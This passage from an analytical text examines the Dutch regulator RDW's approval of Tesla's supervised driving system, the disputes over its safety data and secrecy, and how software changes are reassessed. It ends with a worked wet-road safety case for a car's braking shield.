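Tesla's evidence included over 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers, over 4,500 track scenarios, and documents on more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, spent over 3,000 hours testing and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. The statistics compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not.

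Almost all of this is evidence about how people and software behave together. A comparison like RDW's would favour the system if the people in the test cars were more attentive than ordinary owners, or drove on easier roads. RDW's experts may have corrected for such differences, but outsiders cannot check because the file is not public.

Independent researchers described the safety statistics that Tesla gave RDW as misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied the data were misleading. RDW said it had checked how Tesla collected the data and had not relied on them alone. It also said it cannot always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially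 sensitive information during an approval.

RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. In the United States, Tesla also blacked out parts of its reports on two fatal crashes as confidential business information. In both, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a live motorway lane. The hidden parts include the software version, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later release corrected the fault. (RDW says that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable.)

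In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asks how RDW established that the system is equally safe in countries with different roads and traffic. It also objects that a committee that meets behind closed doors could extend one national approval to the whole EU. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. This pressure makes an unpublished approval file harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that RDW gave in.

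Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods secret from competitors. That interest hardly covers the number of incidents, the kilometres driven on each type of road, or the definition of an incident. Such details matter for judging RDW's own claims. When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, it called the system "at least as safe", a weaker claim that needs less evidence.

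RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. If RDW would have learned of every such incident, the true rate is probably below one per 8 million kilometres. But RDW's explanation does not define "relevant", and a driver was supposed to be supervising throughout.

The EU committee may vote on 15 December 2026, after a postponement reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety-related changes.

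### When the software changes

Drivers could originally set Tesla's approved system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which ETSC said broke UN and EU rules. In November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

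RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, and would have no unintended effects. It therefore left the approval unchanged and informed the nine other EU countries that had adopted it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). In effect, RDW let Tesla keep its approval because the change was local. But lowering a limit on a setting is much easier to assess than changing a network's weights.

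UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system, and to return to the authority if it does. European aviation rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Both sets of rules depend on what a change affects, so evidence that a change is local can help. However, neither contains a test for showing that a change to a learned controller is local, and the developer has to persuade the authority case by case.

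Which evidence the developer can reuse depends on the kind of change. If she retrains the network, her requirements and her checks of the old data still apply, but the old test results and proofs do not. After a patch such as ReachECO's, an approver can inspect the list of changed cells, but the developer still has to recheck the closed loop.

If a new module meets the old one's contract, the developer can reuse the evidence about the other modules, but the authority can accept this only if the contract was part of the original safety case. If the authority has seen only tests of the whole car, it cannot tell which of them a new perception module could affect. It then has good reason to repeat them all, because a change can disrupt features that nobody touched, as Waymo's new prediction method did.

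### A list of evidence for the wet road

Suppose the engineer now wants approval for rain, which halves the example car's braking rate from 8 to 4 metres per second squared. The car has a shield that orders full braking when the reported gap gets too short. She changes only the braking rate in the shield's formula, so at a closing speed of 20 metres per second its threshold rises from 34 metres to

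20²/(2 × 4) + 2 + 5 + 2 = 59 metres.

The terms after the braking distance allow for the time between decisions, the minimum gap and the radar error. Her safety case for the change could contain the following evidence:

| Evidence | What it has to show | What she can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the change | Only the braking rate differs, and the network's weights are identical | The approved version, for comparison |
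| Braking measurements | The brakes deliver at least 4 on every wet surface where the car may drive | Nothing |
| Radar tests in rain | The error is still at most 2 metres | The test method |
| Proof for the shield | Braking from a reported 59 metres keeps the gap at 5 or more | The old proof, with the new rate |
| Tests of rain detection | The wet setting is active before the gap falls to 59 metres | Nothing |
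| Simulated approaches in rain | The car also copes with late brakes and other disturbances | The old scenes, with new physics |
| Dry-road reruns | No run that used to succeed now fails | The old results, for comparison |
| Reliability of the shield | It works every time the car approaches another in rain | Part of the old evidence |
| Monitoring plan | She will learn of weak braking and missed rain, and can restrict the car quickly | The existing reporting system |

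The braking measurements matter most, because the proof assumes their result. If the road allows braking at only 3.5 metres per second squared, the car can hit the one ahead at nearly 4 metres per second, even though the proof is correct. Even if she measures 300 stops and none is below 4 metres per second squared, up to 1% of stops could still be weaker, so she may have to use a lower rate in the formula or exclude the worst roads and heaviest rain.

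If the car fails to detect rain, the threshold stays at 34 metres and the collision speed can reach about 13 metres per second. If it reports rain on a dry road, it brakes 25 metres too early. The dry-road reruns should therefore include some with the wet setting on and traffic close behind.

She should expect a fuller review than Tesla had for its speed setting, because this change is meant to alter how the car drives. The approver may also notice that it alters the shield's role. On a dry road, the network normally brakes in time and the shield is a backup. If the network fails to brake on one approach in 1,000, the shield fails on one in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one approach in 10 million. In rain, the unchanged network still waits until 34 metres to brake, so the shield has to act on every approach at this speed. The car then crashes whenever the shield fails,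 which is on one approach in 10,000, or 1,000 times as often as on a dry road. To make the shield a backup again, she would have to retrain the network to brake earlier in rain, but then she could no longer use its unchanged weights as evidence.
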